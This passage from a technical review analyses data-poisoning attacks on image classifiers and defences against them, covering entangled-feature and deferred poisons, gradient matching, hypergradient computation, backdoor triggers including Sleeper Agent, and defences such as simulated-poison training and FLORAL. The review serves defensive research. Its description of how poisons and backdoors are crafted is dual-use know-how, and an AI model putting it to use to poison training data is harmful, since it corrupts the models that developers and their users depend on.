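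Entangled-feature poisons make the features of different classes overlap. Most earlier poisons add spurious features, which adversarial training can remove. Entanglement instead makes the genuine features less informative. If images of cats and dogs come to share the patterns that used to separate them, those patterns no longer help a network tell them apart. The inner maximisation cannot restore the lost information, since it only searches for changes that make classification harder.

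Against this poison, adversarial training may be worse than no defence. When Zhu, Yu and Gao tested the poison on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 83.1% accuracy and adversarial training 73.6%. Strong random changes to the images during training, such as cropping them, altering their colours and converting them to greyscale, gave 90.8%. However, a developer can't rely on the attacker having prepared for a kind of training the developer doesn't use, because Wen and colleagues also demonstrate a hybrid attack that harms both ordinary and adversarial training.

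### Deferred poisoning

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, describe an attack that aims to leave the model's measured accuracy normal while making the model fragile, even to natural disturbances such as fog or poor light. The principle concerns the shape of the loss around each image. For a small change $h$ to an image $x$,

$$L(x + h) \;\approx\; L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h^\top H h$$

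where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The poison keeps $L(x)$ low, so the network still classifies the image correctly, but pushes training towards a network for which $H$ is large. The loss then rises steeply as soon as the image changes.

The poison radius was only 3/255. Most of the experiments used ordinary training and so had no training radius. He et al. measured fragility by the smallest change that made the network err, as a percentage of the image's size. For a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, this percentage fell from 0.28% to 0.09%, while accuracy stayed at 72%.

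The poison was more conspicuous on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the accuracy of VGG16, an older image network, from 89% to 75%. An attentive developer would probably notice that drop. The same network also became very sensitive to random noise in the test images, with an accuracy of 45% instead of 80%.

Adversarial training helped only partly. For a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10, it raised the smallest harmful change from 0.39% to 0.79%, still below the 1.24% for a network trained normally on clean data. A curvature penalty, which the team designed to counter this attack, raised it to 1.54% but reduced accuracy to 71%. It is uncertain how well the attack would work on a properly trained network, because the networks in these tests were not very accurate to begin with. The ResNet-18 reached 81% on clean CIFAR-10, whereas the same architecture reached 94.6% with ordinary training in the tests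 by Wang and colleagues.

### Why the proven bound survives

All four attacks are consistent with the bound on clean loss that Tao and colleagues proved in 2021, which assumes that the training radius is at least as large as the poison radius.

Inducing noise breaks the assumption about the radius. At a training radius of 8/255, the clean images lie outside the regions that the inner maximisation searches, so a low adversarial loss does not guarantee a low loss on them. If the poison radius had been 8/255, robust accuracy above 95% on the poisoned images would have guaranteed accuracy at least as high on the clean originals, and a developer who wrongly assumed that poison radius would have relied on this guarantee. The assumption does hold at a training radius of 32/255, but the guarantee is of little use there because the network classifies only about a third of clean test images correctly,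 with or without poison.

Entangled-feature poisons satisfy the theorem's assumption and exploit its loose bound. Even without poison, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks resist attack on only about 70% of their training images, yet they classify about 85% of clean test images correctly. The theorem only guarantees accuracy of about 70%, so a drop in test accuracy from 85% to 72% is consistent with it. If an attack went further and made the network fail on more of the clean training images, the theorem implies that the adversarial loss on the poisoned images would also rise, which the developer could see. Part of the drop may also come from the difference between training images and new ones, which the theorem does not cover.

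The other two attacks harm the model's robustness to slightly altered inputs, while the bound limits only the loss on clean ones. A model can have a low loss on clean inputs and still fail when somebody alters them slightly, as Tao and colleagues point out about their own earlier theorem. The version with twice the radius extends the guarantee to altered inputs, but at a radius of 16/255 the adversarial loss on CIFAR-10 is usually high.

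### Detection and other replies

Besides raising the training radius, a developer can check whether the data look poisoned before choosing a defence. Zhu, Yu and Gao train a simple two-layer network and measure how well it fits the training images. It fitted 57.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 images but at least 97.5% of the images for each of six poisons, so they treat anything above 70% as suspicious. The network fits poisoned data well because most poisons are much easier to learn than photographs. They report that their detection methods also work on inducing noise and the 2022 stability attack.

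They also propose a defence that needs less computation, which combines strong random image changes with adversarial noise computed against the simple network. It did better than adversarial training on entangled features, reaching 88.2%, but much worse on an error-maximising poison similar to Fowl and colleagues', where it reached 61.2% and adversarial training reached 84.8%. Neither the test nor the defence has a guarantee. An attacker who knew about the test could look for poison that a simple network can't easily fit.

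### When the attacker controls only part of the data

In the main results for all four attacks, the attacker alters every training image. This is realistic in a case Tao and colleagues describe, where an organisation releases its own data for others to examine but does not want competitors to build robust models from them. It is much less realistic for an outsider who contributes some images to a data set scraped from the web.

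Wang et al. and Tao et al. both repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with a mixture of clean and poisoned images, and compared the results with training on the clean images alone. The training radius was 8/255. The first two rows give the percentage accuracy on clean test images, and the last two give it under a standard attack.

| Share of images poisoned | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
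| Inducing noise, all images | 84.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 56.5 |
| Clean part alone | 84.1 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 74.0 | – |
| Stability attack, all images | 50.6 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 37.6 |
| Clean part alone | 49.8 | 47.2 | 45.0 | 38.0 | – |

In every column with a comparison, the network did better when trained with the poisoned images than without them. An attacker who controls 20% of the data would do more harm by withholding the images than by poisoning them. With enough clean examples of each class, the network presumably has to learn the genuine features, because the false clues don't work on those examples.

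Deferred poisoning follows a similar pattern. When He and colleagues tested it on VGG16 and CIFAR-10, poisoning 20% of the images had little effect, and two of the three measures of robustness even improved. The harm began at 40%, where the smallest change that fooled the network fell from 1.19% to 0.73%. Accuracy was still 87%, two points below normal, so a partial attack is harder to notice than a complete one. Wen and colleagues report that entangled features also work when the attacker poisons only part of the data.

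Poisoning a small fraction of the training data is more dangerous when the attacker wants the model to make only one mistake. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes a clean-label targeted attack designed for adversarially trained models, on the reasoning that they rely on different features from ordinary ones. With a poison radius of 16/255, the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 once the attacker controlled about 4% of the training images, or 2,000.

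## Training against simulated poisoning attacks

Adversarial training changes an image to raise the model's loss on that same image, whereas a targeted poisoning attack changes training images to cause an error on a different one. Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to this threat by poisoning part of every training batch and teaching the model to classify the images the attack targets correctly anyway. They call the result poison immunity. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies a similar idea to wrong labels.

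### Shortening the game to one training step

Let $x_t$ be the target image, $y_t$ its correct label and $y_{adv}$ the label the attacker wants. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, write the attacker's task as a bilevel problem like the one from Cinà and colleagues, except that the attacker wants the trained model to have a low loss on $x_t$ with the label $y_{adv}$. A defender who took this game literally would look for a training procedure $T$ that does well against the best possible poison:

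$$\min_T \ \max_\delta \ L(f_{T(D_\delta)}(x_t), y_t)$$

Here $D_\delta$ is the data set after the attacker's changes $\delta$, and $T(D_\delta)$ is the set of parameters that training on it produces. Nobody can solve this for a neural network. Even testing one $\delta$ against one training procedure takes a complete training run, and the defender doesn't know the attacker's target.

The way out is to look at one training step instead of the whole run. Let $g_p$ be the average gradient on the poisoned images, and $g_t$ the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target. A step of size $\eta$ on the poison changes the parameters by $-\eta g_p$, so the attacker's loss changes by approximately

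$$-\eta \ g_t \cdot g_p$$

The better the two gradients line up, the more the step helps the attacker. Gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, therefore chooses the poison to minimise $1 - \cos(g_t, g_p)$, which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attack needs only the gradients of a network the attacker already has. A defender can use the network being trained, at any point in training.

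### The algorithm

For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It splits the batch at random. One part will become poison, and the other part supplies stand-in targets.
2. It gives the stand-in targets wrong labels.
3. In five gradient steps, it makes small changes to the first part so that training on those images would push the current model towards the wrong labels.
4. It restores the correct labels of the stand-in targets.
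5. It updates the model on the poisoned images and the stand-in targets together, then discards the poison.

A model with two classes shows what the last two steps achieve. Let $z$ be the model's score for the target's correct class and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ its probability. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\nabla_\theta z$ with the correct label and $p\,\nabla_\theta z$ with the wrong one, so the two point in exactly opposite directions. Training on poison that imitates the second gradient pushes the score down, and training on the correctly labelled target pushes it back up. This correction grows as the poison takes effect, because its factor, $1-p$, rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With more than two classes, the gradients are no longer exact opposites, but the principle is similar.

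The simulated attacker is much weaker than a real one in some ways. It has five steps to craft the poison and looks only one update ahead, while a real attacker can spend days crafting poison that stays in the data for the whole run. The defender compensates by poisoning more images. The strongest version of the defence poisons 75% of a batch of 128, or 96 images, whereas a real attacker who controls 1% of the data has about one image in a batch of that size.

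Training against simulated poisoning attacks is a heuristic, with no guarantee comparable to the bound on clean loss that ordinary adversarial training provides. A network that resists thousands of short simulated attacks may still fail against a long real one, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

### Results against targeted attacks

Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials of the gradient-matching attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change 500 of the 50,000 training images by up to 16/255. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials without a defence and in none with simulated-poison training, even though the team had adapted the poison to the defence. The defence may still not stop the attack every time, because an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

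The success rate of MetaPoison, an attack that looks several training steps ahead when crafting poison, fell from 69.5% to 10%. This result is weaker evidence because the team used ready-made MetaPoison images for ten targets, and those images were not designed with this defence in mind.

Feature collision attacks are aimed mainly at developers who retrain the last layer of a pretrained network. The attacker changes a training image until its features, the network's internal description of it, resemble those of the target. The last layer learns to give these features the training image's label, so it gives the target the same label. A variant called Convex Polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, so that the target falls into the same class. This variant still succeeded 40% of the time against the defence.

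The protection also depends heavily on how much poison the defender simulates. All three papers measured an attack success rate of 0% when the defender poisoned three-quarters of each batch. At lower shares, Geiping and colleagues found that 70% to 90% of attacks succeeded, but two later papers reported much lower rates with the same poison radius. Yang and colleagues measured 35% when a quarter of each batch was poisoned and 10% at a half, while Liu and colleagues measured 15% and 10%.

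The gap is probably because neither later paper reports adapting the poison to this defence. If so, a developer who read only the later tests would think that defending a model by poisoning half of each training batch makes it nearly safe, when an attacker who knows about the defence would usually succeed.

### Protection, accuracy and time

Geiping and colleagues say their method offers a better trade-off than adversarial training or differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. Liu and colleagues' comparison largely supports this claim. They used gradient matching to make 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, again altering 1% of the images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and trained for 80 passes through the data instead of the original 40.

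| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% | – |
| Simulated poison, 25% of each batch | 15% | 93.3% | 2 h 39 min |
| Simulated poison, 50% | 10% | 92.8% | 3 h 41 min |
| Simulated poison, 75% | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 92.0% | 2 h 37 min |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | 75% | 93.7% | 2 h 55 min |
| Clustering filter | 45% | 87.7% | 1 h 1 min |
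| Differential privacy | 5% | 75.7% | 38 min |
| Dropping isolated examples (EPIC) | 0% | 90.0% | 48 min |
| Friendly noise plus random noise | 0% | 91.5% | 37 min |

Adversarial training does badly here, though it works well against many availability attacks. The nearest-neighbour filter, which discards images whose labels disagree with those of similar images, stopped none of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Yang and colleagues found that effective poison lies inside its own class at some stages of training and near the boundary at others. When they instead dropped the examples with the highest loss, they removed more clean images than poison. Differential privacy, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, stops most attacks but lowers accuracy by nearly 18 points.

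The last two rows list defences that the laboratory developed. EPIC, from Yang and colleagues, repeatedly drops examples whose gradients resemble no others in their class. Liu and colleagues add friendly noise to each image, which is the largest change that leaves the model's output almost the same, and then add fresh random noise at every training step.

Yang and Mirzasoleiman worked on both papers, so both tests come from one group, which had competing defences to promote. The group had no obvious reason to favour simulated-poison training, so its confirmation of the 0% figure is more credible. I would be more careful with the timings, but the differences are large enough that the ranking is unlikely to change.

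Yang and colleagues tested the defence with a poison radius of 8/255 and 40 passes through the data. Ordinary training took 15 minutes, while the strongest version of the defence took 2 hours 26 minutes, nearly ten times as long. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 88.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, they poisoned half of each batch and tested the defence against a feature-based attack called Bullseye Polytope. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 40% to 0%, but accuracy fell from 61.8% to 53.5% and training took seven hours instead of one.

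The computing time required also limits what anyone has been able to test. Gradient matching at 8/255 succeeded 25% of the time after 40 passes and 45% of the time after 200, a standard length for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues did not run simulated-poison training for 200 passes because it would have taken too long, so it is not known whether the protection lasts through a run of that length.

### When random changes beat the search

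The result that counts most against worst-case training is in the original paper. Geiping and colleagues also tested two ways of training a network to resist a backdoor whose trigger was a patch of noise. The first searched for the patch that would do the most harm to the current model. Training took over six hours, and the backdoor still worked 62.7% of the time. The second pasted random image patches into the training images. Training took 17 minutes, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 25.8%.

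Random patches are individually weaker than those found by a short gradient search, but they are more varied and may be better at teaching the network that a patch is unrelated to the class. The search finds only one of a vast number of possible patches, one that happens to suit the current network, and the network can learn to resist that kind of patch while remaining vulnerable to others. In theory, the search should work better because it would find the most harmful patch.

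The search may also have had the wrong goal. A backdoor trigger works because it repeatedly appears with the same label in the training data, so it need not be a patch that confuses a network that has never seen it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a backdoor that works a quarter of the time is still a serious problem.

Random changes also did surprisingly well against gradient matching. When Liu and colleagues added only uniform random noise of up to 32/255, none of the attacks succeeded and accuracy was 91.6%, slightly higher than with simulated poison at the 75% setting. They argue that a small change can give an image a foreign gradient only where the loss is very uneven, so the poison stops working when noise shifts the image slightly. Simulated-poison training also alters the images it receives, including any real poison among them, so part of its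 protection may come from this disturbance rather than from learning to resist simulated attacks.

The size of the noise matters. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Geiping and colleagues that small random noise fails to stop the attacks and reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested their full defence against an adaptive version of a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent, in which the attacker included the defence's noise when crafting the poison. The attack's success rate rose from 21.5% to about 31%, a difference within the margin of error.

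Random changes can't always replace the search, since random noise hardly helped against the availability attacks that Tao and colleagues stopped with adversarial training. A sensible developer would still try random changes of the same size and shape first, and spend compute on a search only if it works clearly better.

### Poisoned labels

None of this helps much when the attacker changes only the labels, not the images. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that an attacker may flip labels at random or choose the flips that do the most damage. In the survey's spam-filtering example, marking a small fraction of spam as legitimate noticeably weakens the filter.

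The damage depends on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a linear support vector machine lost 2.75 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits with 5% of the labels flipped, and 4.95 points with 20%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points.

Bal and colleagues call their defence FLORAL, for "Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning". It trains a kernel support vector machine, which classifies a new input $x$ by comparing it with the training examples:

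$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\, y_j\, k(x, x_j) + b\Big), \qquad k(x, x') = e^{-\gamma\|x - x'\|^2}$$

The labels $y_j$ are +1 or −1. The similarity $k$ is close to 1 for inputs that are nearly the same and close to 0 for very different ones. The number $\lambda_j$, between 0 and a limit $C$, is the influence of example $j$. Training gives no influence to examples that lie safely on the correct side of the boundary, and a lot to those that lie near it or on the wrong side. It does this by solving

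$$\min_\lambda \ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda_j\, y_i y_j\, k(x_i, x_j) - \sum_i \lambda_i \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i y_i \lambda_i = 0, \quad 0 \le \lambda_i \le C$$

Bal and colleagues reject the obvious worst-case defence, which would flip whichever labels raise the loss most. The usual loss for these classifiers is $\max(0,\, 1 - y s)$, where $s$ is the score before taking the sign. Flipping the label of an example with a score of 3 raises its loss from 0 to 4, while flipping one with a score of 0.5 raises it from 0.5 to 1.5. The worst case therefore consists of flips deep inside a class. They reject it because such flips are easy to spot and this type of classifier already tolerates them fairly well.

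FLORAL's simulated attacker flips influential labels instead. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It lists the $B$ examples with the largest influence.
2. It picks $k$ of them at random, usually half, and flips their labels.
3. It takes a gradient step to adjust all the influences to the flipped labels.
4. It moves the influences to the nearest values that satisfy the two constraints, and starts the next round from there.

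Suppose a flipped example $p$ has a neighbour $j$ with the same original label. The flip lowers the derivative for $\lambda_j$ by $2\lambda_p k(x_p, x_j)$, so the gradient step gives the neighbour more influence. The boundary then depends on more examples and less on any single label. Bal and colleagues observed smoother boundaries in their experiments.

The algorithm can also undo real poisoning. A wrongly labelled example usually lies on the wrong side of the boundary and has a large influence, so the algorithm is likely to flip its label, which corrects it. On an artificial data set, FLORAL restored 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels, but that figure doesn't account for the correct labels it flipped.

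Bal and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium of the game if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps, and if no ties in influence occur at that equilibrium. The proof gives no limit on how much accuracy an attacker can destroy.

### How FLORAL performed

The team used three data sets with two classes each. Moon is an artificial set of points in a plane, 500 of them for training. MNIST-1vs7 contains 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. IMDB contains film reviews, 20,000 of them for training. The language model RoBERTa had turned each review into a list of 768 numbers. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test data, averaged over five runs. The relabelling method corrects labels that disagree with those of nearby examples, and the clustering filter removes suspicious examples.

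| Data set and share of labels flipped | Plain support vector machine | FLORAL | Relabelling | Clustering filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, none | 96.8 | 96.6 | 88.1 | 94.1 |
| Moon, 10% | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Moon, 15% | 82.3 | 91.7 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| Moon, 25% | 71.7 | 76.8 | 72.1 | 69.7 |
| MNIST-1vs7, 10% | 92.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| MNIST-1vs7, 25% | 74.1 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 82.2 |
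| IMDB, 25% | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 88.9 |
| IMDB, 40% | 85.8 | 86.4 | 70.6 | 85.9 |

FLORAL loses almost no accuracy on clean data, and it clearly helps at the higher poisoning levels on Moon and MNIST-1vs7. Its advantage over the clustering filter on MNIST-1vs7 is less than one percentage point. The team set the filters' parameters to match the true poisoning level, which favours the filters, but also tried several flipping budgets for FLORAL on Moon and reported the best one. Small budgets worked best on clean data and larger ones on heavily poisoned data, so a developer who doesn't know the poisoning level has to guess which budget to use.

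On IMDB, Bal and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between FLORAL and RoBERTa itself. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy and RoBERTa 77.2%. However, a plain support vector machine trained on the same RoBERTa representation as FLORAL reached 85.8%, so the simulated game accounts for only 0.6 points of the 9.2-point gain. The rest comes from using that representation with a simpler classifier. The description of the experiment suggests that RoBERTa learned the representation from correct labels. If so, the classifiers that used it had an advantage over the version of RoBERTa trained on flipped labels.

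Ordinary adversarial training barely helped against heavy label poisoning. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a small neural network reached 64.7% accuracy on the Moon dataset without it and 65.5% with it.

### The attacks FLORAL faced

The table's results come from a different attack on each dataset. The Moon attack flipped the labels of points far from a linear classifier's boundary. The IMDB attack flipped the labels to which a RoBERTa model trained on clean labels was most sensitive. The MNIST-1vs7 attack used the same rule as the simulated attacker in FLORAL's training, so that test favours FLORAL.

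Three attacks from earlier papers, alfa, alfa-tilt and LFA, are more informative. Alfa chooses flips that maximise the difference in loss between a classifier trained on the altered labels and one trained on the originals, and the other two are related methods. With 25% of the labels flipped on Moon, FLORAL's final accuracy was 76.3% against alfa, 82.4% against alfa-tilt and 90.3% against LFA, compared with 75.0%, 72.2% and 82.2% for the plain support vector machine. With 10% flipped, relabelling did much better than FLORAL against alfa, reaching 95.4% compared with 90.2%. Against LFA, relabelling and FLORAL were about level at both 10% and 25%.

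None of these attackers designed poison specifically to defeat FLORAL. One who did could flip the labels of groups of neighbouring examples together. The wrong labels would then support each other, have less influence individually, and appear less often on the list of candidates for flipping. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may work less well under other attacks, and no independent test of it seems to have been published.

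Large data sets are another obstacle. A kernel support vector machine compares every training example with every other, which means 400 million comparisons for the 20,000 film reviews and a trillion for a million examples. Bal and colleagues replace a slow part of each round, the return to permitted values, with a faster approximation, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the number of examples.

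## Why the computation grows: derivatives taken through training

Methods that model how poison changes the trained model need higher-order derivatives, meaning derivatives of derivatives. This is often given as the reason robust optimisation in general takes so much computation, but adversarial training and reweighting methods such as CVaR use only ordinary gradients. Even in the methods that need higher-order derivatives, the amount of computation usually depends more on the number of training steps the calculation passes through than on the order of the derivative.

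### Derivatives in each method

A gradient takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a gradient takes about 3 units, where one unit is a forward pass. CVaR and DORO need one gradient and a sort, so an update still takes about 3 units. For linear models, the weight penalty from Wasserstein sets avoids the inner search. Adversarial training with seven inner steps needs eight gradients, or about 24 units. All eight are first derivatives, so the extra computation comes from repeating the gradient calculation.

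A developer can replace the search with a penalty on input gradients. For a small training radius $r$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \;\approx\; L(f_\theta(x), y) + r\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where the last term adds up how sensitive the loss is to each pixel. To update the parameters, the training program has to differentiate a gradient, which takes second derivatives. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, estimate that a backward pass over a backward pass takes two to three times the operations of a normal one. An update with the penalty then costs 7 to 9 units, about a third of the price of adversarial training. Second derivatives save time here. The drawback is that the penalty treats the loss as a straight line around each image, so it underestimates the worst case where the loss curves upwards.

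Simulated-poison training also uses second derivatives. To improve the poison, the simulated attacker compares two gradients with respect to the parameters and differentiates that comparison with respect to the pixels. A defender could also calculate how a change in the parameters would alter the resulting poison, but this requires differentiating the crafting steps themselves, which takes third derivatives. Geiping and colleagues avoid this by treating the finished poison as fixed data.

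| Method | Highest derivative | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, DORO | First | One gradient per update |
| Adversarial training | First | Several gradients per update |
| Penalty on input gradients | Second | One backward pass over another |
| Simulated-poison training | Second | Several such double passes per update |
| Bilevel poisoning | Second | The inverse Hessian, or many training steps |
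| Differentiating through the attacker's crafting | Third | All crafting steps, kept in memory |

### When the inner search needs no derivative

Adversarial training also treats the result of its search as fixed, but there a theorem often justifies it. The worst change $\delta^\star$ depends on the parameters, so the full derivative of the worst-case loss has two terms:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L(\theta, \delta^\star(\theta)) \;=\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta^\star}{d\theta}$$

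The last factor would require second derivatives, but the whole second term is zero if $\delta^\star$ is the unique worst change. This result is the envelope theorem, known in this setting as Danskin's theorem. If $\delta^\star$ lies inside the permitted region, the loss is level there, so $\partial L/\partial\delta = 0$. If it lies on the edge, the loss may still rise outwards, but $\delta^\star$ cannot move outwards, and small moves along the edge leave the loss unchanged to first order.

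A short search loses this benefit. With no limit on $\delta$, the loss $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ is largest at $\delta = \theta$. This worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $\theta$. The theorem gives the same answer, since $\partial L/\partial\theta = \delta = \theta$. Now suppose the search starts at zero, takes one gradient step of size 0.5 and stops at $\delta = \theta/2$. A developer who treats that result as fixed gets a slope of $\theta/2$, but the loss that the short search reaches is $3\theta^2/8$, which has a slope of $3\theta/4$. The developer's slope omits the second term, which is $\theta/4$, and even with that term it would differ from the true worst-case slope of $\theta$.

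For images, restoring the second term would seldom help. The usual search moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere, so differentiating through the whole search would produce the same update with more computation. An inexact search should be corrected by improving the search itself.

The theorem also requires the attacker to maximise the same loss that the learner minimises. In simulated-poison training, however, the attacker maximises the agreement between two gradients, while the learner minimises the classification loss. The third-derivative term may therefore not be zero, however good the search is, so dropping it is an approximation that only experiments can justify.

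### The hypergradient

An attacker who wants to know how a poisoned pixel affects the trained model faces the same mismatch. Write $F(\theta, \delta)$ for the training loss on data that include the poison $\delta$, and $G(\theta)$ for the loss on clean examples, which the attacker wants to raise. Training stops at parameters $\theta^\star$ where the gradient of the training loss is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta^\star(\delta), \delta) = 0$$

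This remains true when the poison changes slightly and the model settles again. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\delta$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\delta} + M = 0, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta^2}, \quad M = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}$$

Solving for $d\theta^\star/d\delta$ and applying the chain rule produces the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dG}{d\delta} \;=\; -\,\nabla_\theta G^\top \; H^{-1} \; M$$

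The rightmost factor, the mixed matrix $M$, measures how a change to the poison alters the training gradient. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts that alteration into how far the parameters must move to bring the gradient back to zero, which is a short distance where the training loss is sharply curved and a long one where it is nearly flat. The gradient $\nabla_\theta G$ converts that movement into harm on clean data.

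The mean with weight decay provides a check. Let the estimate $c$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - c)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}c^2$$

Here $H = n + \lambda$ and $M = -1$ for any one point, so moving that point by a small amount moves the estimate by that amount divided by $n + \lambda$. Solving for the estimate directly gives $c = \sum x_i/(n+\lambda)$, which confirms this. With nine zeros, a planted 10 and no decay, the estimate moves by a tenth of any change to the planted point. With a decay constant of 10, it moves by a twentieth.

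For a neural network, $H$ is hard to store and invert. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which take up 44 megabytes at four bytes each. Its Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so it has about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ entries and would take up about 500 terabytes. Symmetry would halve the storage, but the attacker would still have to invert the matrix.

The formula also becomes unreliable for neural networks. Engstrom and colleagues explain that it is accurate when training minimises a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex, its Hessian may have no inverse, and developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero.

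An attacker can avoid the inverse Hessian by trying to raise the training loss itself, because the envelope theorem then applies. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tried this on three classifiers of handwritten digits, with poison equal to 3% of the training set. One lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy and the other two became slightly more accurate. When the attack instead targeted the loss on a separate clean set, using the hypergradient, the same classifiers lost 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points. Poison that raises the training loss is poison the model fits badly, which need not reduce its accuracy on other data.

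### Ways round the full Hessian

Computing the hypergradient requires only Hessian-vector products, not the full matrix $H$. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Gradients at two neighbouring points give a good approximation, and automatic differentiation gives the exact value with a small multiple of the computation needed for one gradient. Lu and colleagues use these products in conjugate gradients, an iterative method for finding $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta G$. Each iteration takes one product, so the computation per iteration grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as it does for a gradient. An exact solution could take as many iterations as there are parameters. In practice people stop after a few, and the resulting error is largest in the nearly flat directions.

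**Unrolling.** Instead of assuming that training has converged, the attacker can follow a few training steps and differentiate through them. For steps of size $\eta$,

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta} \;=\; (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta} - \eta M_t$$

In the example with ten points, no decay and $\eta = 0.01$, the accumulated derivative starts at zero, and each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 0.01. It approaches its true value, 0.1, reaching 0.019 after two steps and 0.0998 after sixty. The error shrinks exponentially, but the rate depends on the curvature. In a direction a hundred times flatter, two steps would recover only 0.2% of the true derivative. Truncation in a large network therefore distorts the direction of the hypergradient as well as its size.

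Time grows with the number of steps, and so does memory, because a plain implementation keeps the intermediate results of every step. In experiments at Google DeepMind, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025, *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*) reduced memory more than tenfold in some set-ups and time by up to 25%. They use the symmetry of the Hessian to compute its products with vectors exactly while storing fewer intermediate results. All the public code they checked used the less memory-efficient method.

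**Gradient matching.** Replacing $H^{-1}$ with a single number $\eta$ turns the hypergradient into $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta G^\top M$, which is also the result of unrolling one training step. Gradient matching uses the same idea, but with cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths. The attacker still needs the mixed derivative but can work with one trained network. The approximation weights all parameter directions equally, although the parameters would move much further in directions where the loss is flat.

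Dropping the Hessian from the unrolled steps saves computation, but each step then adds 0.01 to the derivative and nothing reduces it. The error is small after two steps, which give 0.02 instead of 0.019, but sixty steps give 0.6, six times the correct value.

| Calculation | Shift of the estimate per unit shift of the poison |
|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.1 |
| One step, as in gradient matching | 0.01 |
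| Two steps | 0.019 |
| Sixty steps | 0.0998 |
| Sixty steps without the Hessian | 0.6 |

An attacker cannot also drop the mixed derivative $M$. The poison does not appear in the clean loss $G$, so without $M$ the gradient is exactly zero, as Lu and colleagues point out.

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether the extra steps justify the added computation. The team trained one language model to write texts that would imprint a tiny picture of the number 67 on the weights of GPT-2 when GPT-2 trained on them. They differentiated through 1, 8 or 96 training steps. Only 96 steps produced a perfect picture, on the second attempt, though the link between steps and success was weak. The training rule mattered more. The method failed when they differentiated through plain gradient descent, including the one-step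 version that compares gradients, and worked with Adam, the rule that most language model developers use. For a larger model, they could manage only one step.

### What attacks with second derivatives cost

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2017) introduced the first poisoning attack to unroll the training of neural networks. To save memory, the attack runs training backwards, reconstructing earlier parameters from later ones instead of storing them all. The attack worked on small samples. Lu and colleagues ran it on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits and compared it with their own attack, again with 3% poison.

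| Classifier | Back-gradient: points lost | Hours | Lu and colleagues: points lost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.53 | 27 | 2.79 | 1.1 |
| Three-layer network | 0.37 | 239 | 1.50 | 15 |
| Convolutional network | 0.09 | 2,153 | 1.11 | 75 |

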